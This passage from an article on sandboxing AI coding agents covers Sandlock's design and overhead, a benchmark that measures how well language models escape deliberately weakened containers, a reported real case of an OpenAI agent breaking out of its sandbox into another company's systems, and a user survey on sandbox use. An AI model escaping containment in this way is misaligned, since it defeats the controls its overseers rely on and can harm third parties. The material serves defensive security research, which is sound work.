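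For developers who host agents themselves, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated environments such as virtual machines, with outbound traffic only to approved destinations.

### How Sandlock divides the work

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for the commands that an agent runs on a developer's machine. It needs no administrator rights, container image or namespaces. Whenever the kernel can enforce a rule by itself, Sandlock gives the rule to Landlock or seccomp. A supervisor handles rules that depend on the details of a call:

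| Rule | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| which files and directories a command may read or write | Landlock |
| which TCP ports it may connect to, if any host will do | Landlock |
| signals and certain local sockets that reach outside the sandbox | Landlock |
| calls that no command may make | seccomp filter |
| which hosts a command may contact | supervisor |
| which web requests it may send | supervisor and a proxy |
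| how many processes and how much memory it may use | supervisor |
| whether to keep or discard the files it changed | supervisor |

The seccomp filter mainly handles calls that Landlock has no rules for. It refuses some of these, sends the calls that need a decision to the supervisor through user notification, and permits the rest.

Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later because Landlock can't restrict signals and local sockets on older kernels. Salaün advises developers to accept weaker restrictions on older kernels, but Wang and Zheng chose not to support those kernels so that users don't get a weaker sandbox than they expect.

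Suppose a user allows connections only to one package registry, and a command tries to connect:

1. Before the command starts, Sandlock looks up the registry's address and stores it, so later changes to the name's address have no effect.
2. The command calls "connect". The filter passes the call to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the destination from the command's memory and compares the copy with the stored address.
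4. If they match, the supervisor obtains its own descriptor for the command's socket and connects it, using the copied address.
5. The supervisor returns the result to the command, and the kernel never executes the original call.

Starting a program is harder because the supervisor can't call "execve" for another process. It has to let the original call continue, which reopens the race between checking the arguments and using them. Sandlock pauses every thread and process that could change the arguments before it reads them and lets the call proceed. If it can't pause those threads and processes, it refuses the call.

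Developers can use these checks to change the rules while an agent works. For example, installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards often doesn't. A callback, which is a function the developer supplies, can remove network access when the test runner starts. SysComb's state graph also tightens rules between phases, but it has to record them during earlier tests of a known program. Sandlock's callback can use information the agent's software has at the time, such as which tool it has just requested.

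Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names to block attacks, because malicious code can rename a forbidden tool or include its own version. The callback is a way to detect a change of phase, and the other rules have to contain the code.

Sandlock can also give each command in a chain its own restrictions. In one example, the first command can read a private file, and the second receives the contents through a pipe but can't open the file itself. A developer could use this against prompt injection by denying network access to the step that reads untrusted web pages. But an attacker who controls one step can still put misleading text into the data that step passes on. The developer also has to divide the task so that no step needs a dangerous combination of permissions.

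### What five milliseconds buys

On Wang and Zheng's computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time, and the whole run took about 6 milliseconds. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new container, would spend about eight seconds of every minute waiting for Docker. But an agent can also run all its commands in one open container, which largely removes Sandlock's advantage.

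The data store Redis ran as fast under Sandlock as without it. A round trip between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds when network messages passed through the supervisor. This delay hardly matters to an agent, because a reply from a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

Wang and Zheng tested the restrictions with ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted paths or connect to an unlisted host. All ten had the expected result. These checks show that the rules take effect, but not whether they can withstand a determined attacker.

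Wang and Zheng also say that Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. Its blocklist leaves most of the kernel accessible, so Sandlock can contain mistakes and ordinary malicious scripts but protects much less against code that attacks the kernel. They recommend small virtual machines instead for running hostile programs from different customers on one machine.

### Testing whether models can escape

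Leaving out kernel flaws is riskier if agents can exploit them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests how well language models can break out of containers. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each of which puts a model in a container with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four of the weaknesses are in Kubernetes systems, eight in container software or its settings, and six in the kernel or its isolation features.

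The model is told to escape the container, but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it reads a particular file on the host. The host is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still confined. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete it, and two others checked the ratings.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did well on tasks at levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour. Both succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a large number of them.

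Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Its 14 failed attempts probably understate its ability, because the sandbox had stopped responding in all of them. Marchand and colleagues found that models caused such crashes by damaging their own sandboxes during an attack. Outside a test, a crash could alert an administrator.

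Every container in the benchmark had a weakness, so the scores don't measure how often an agent could escape from a well-configured container with current software. The test also had no monitoring to catch an attack in progress. Still, real machines often have known weaknesses for a time, as many did after the disclosure of Copy Fail. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat Docker's isolation as insufficient by default.

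*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites a 2026 escape that did not depend on a planted weakness, in which an OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox and into another company's systems.

### How many users run a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, which runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine on a Mac. Of these, 68 used coding agents:

| Use of a sandbox | Respondents | Share |
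|---|---|---|
| currently use one | 26 | 38.2% |
| used one in the past | 7 | 10.3% |
| never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. SideKernel is designed to remove these obstacles by opening the current folder automatically, forwarding network ports and letting users save the packages they install.

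Prasakis treats the survey as an informal signal. The respondents came from his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. A third worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among other users. But the survey may have undercounted sandbox use, because Codex sandboxes commands by default and some of the 26 respondents who used it may not have realized they were running a sandbox.
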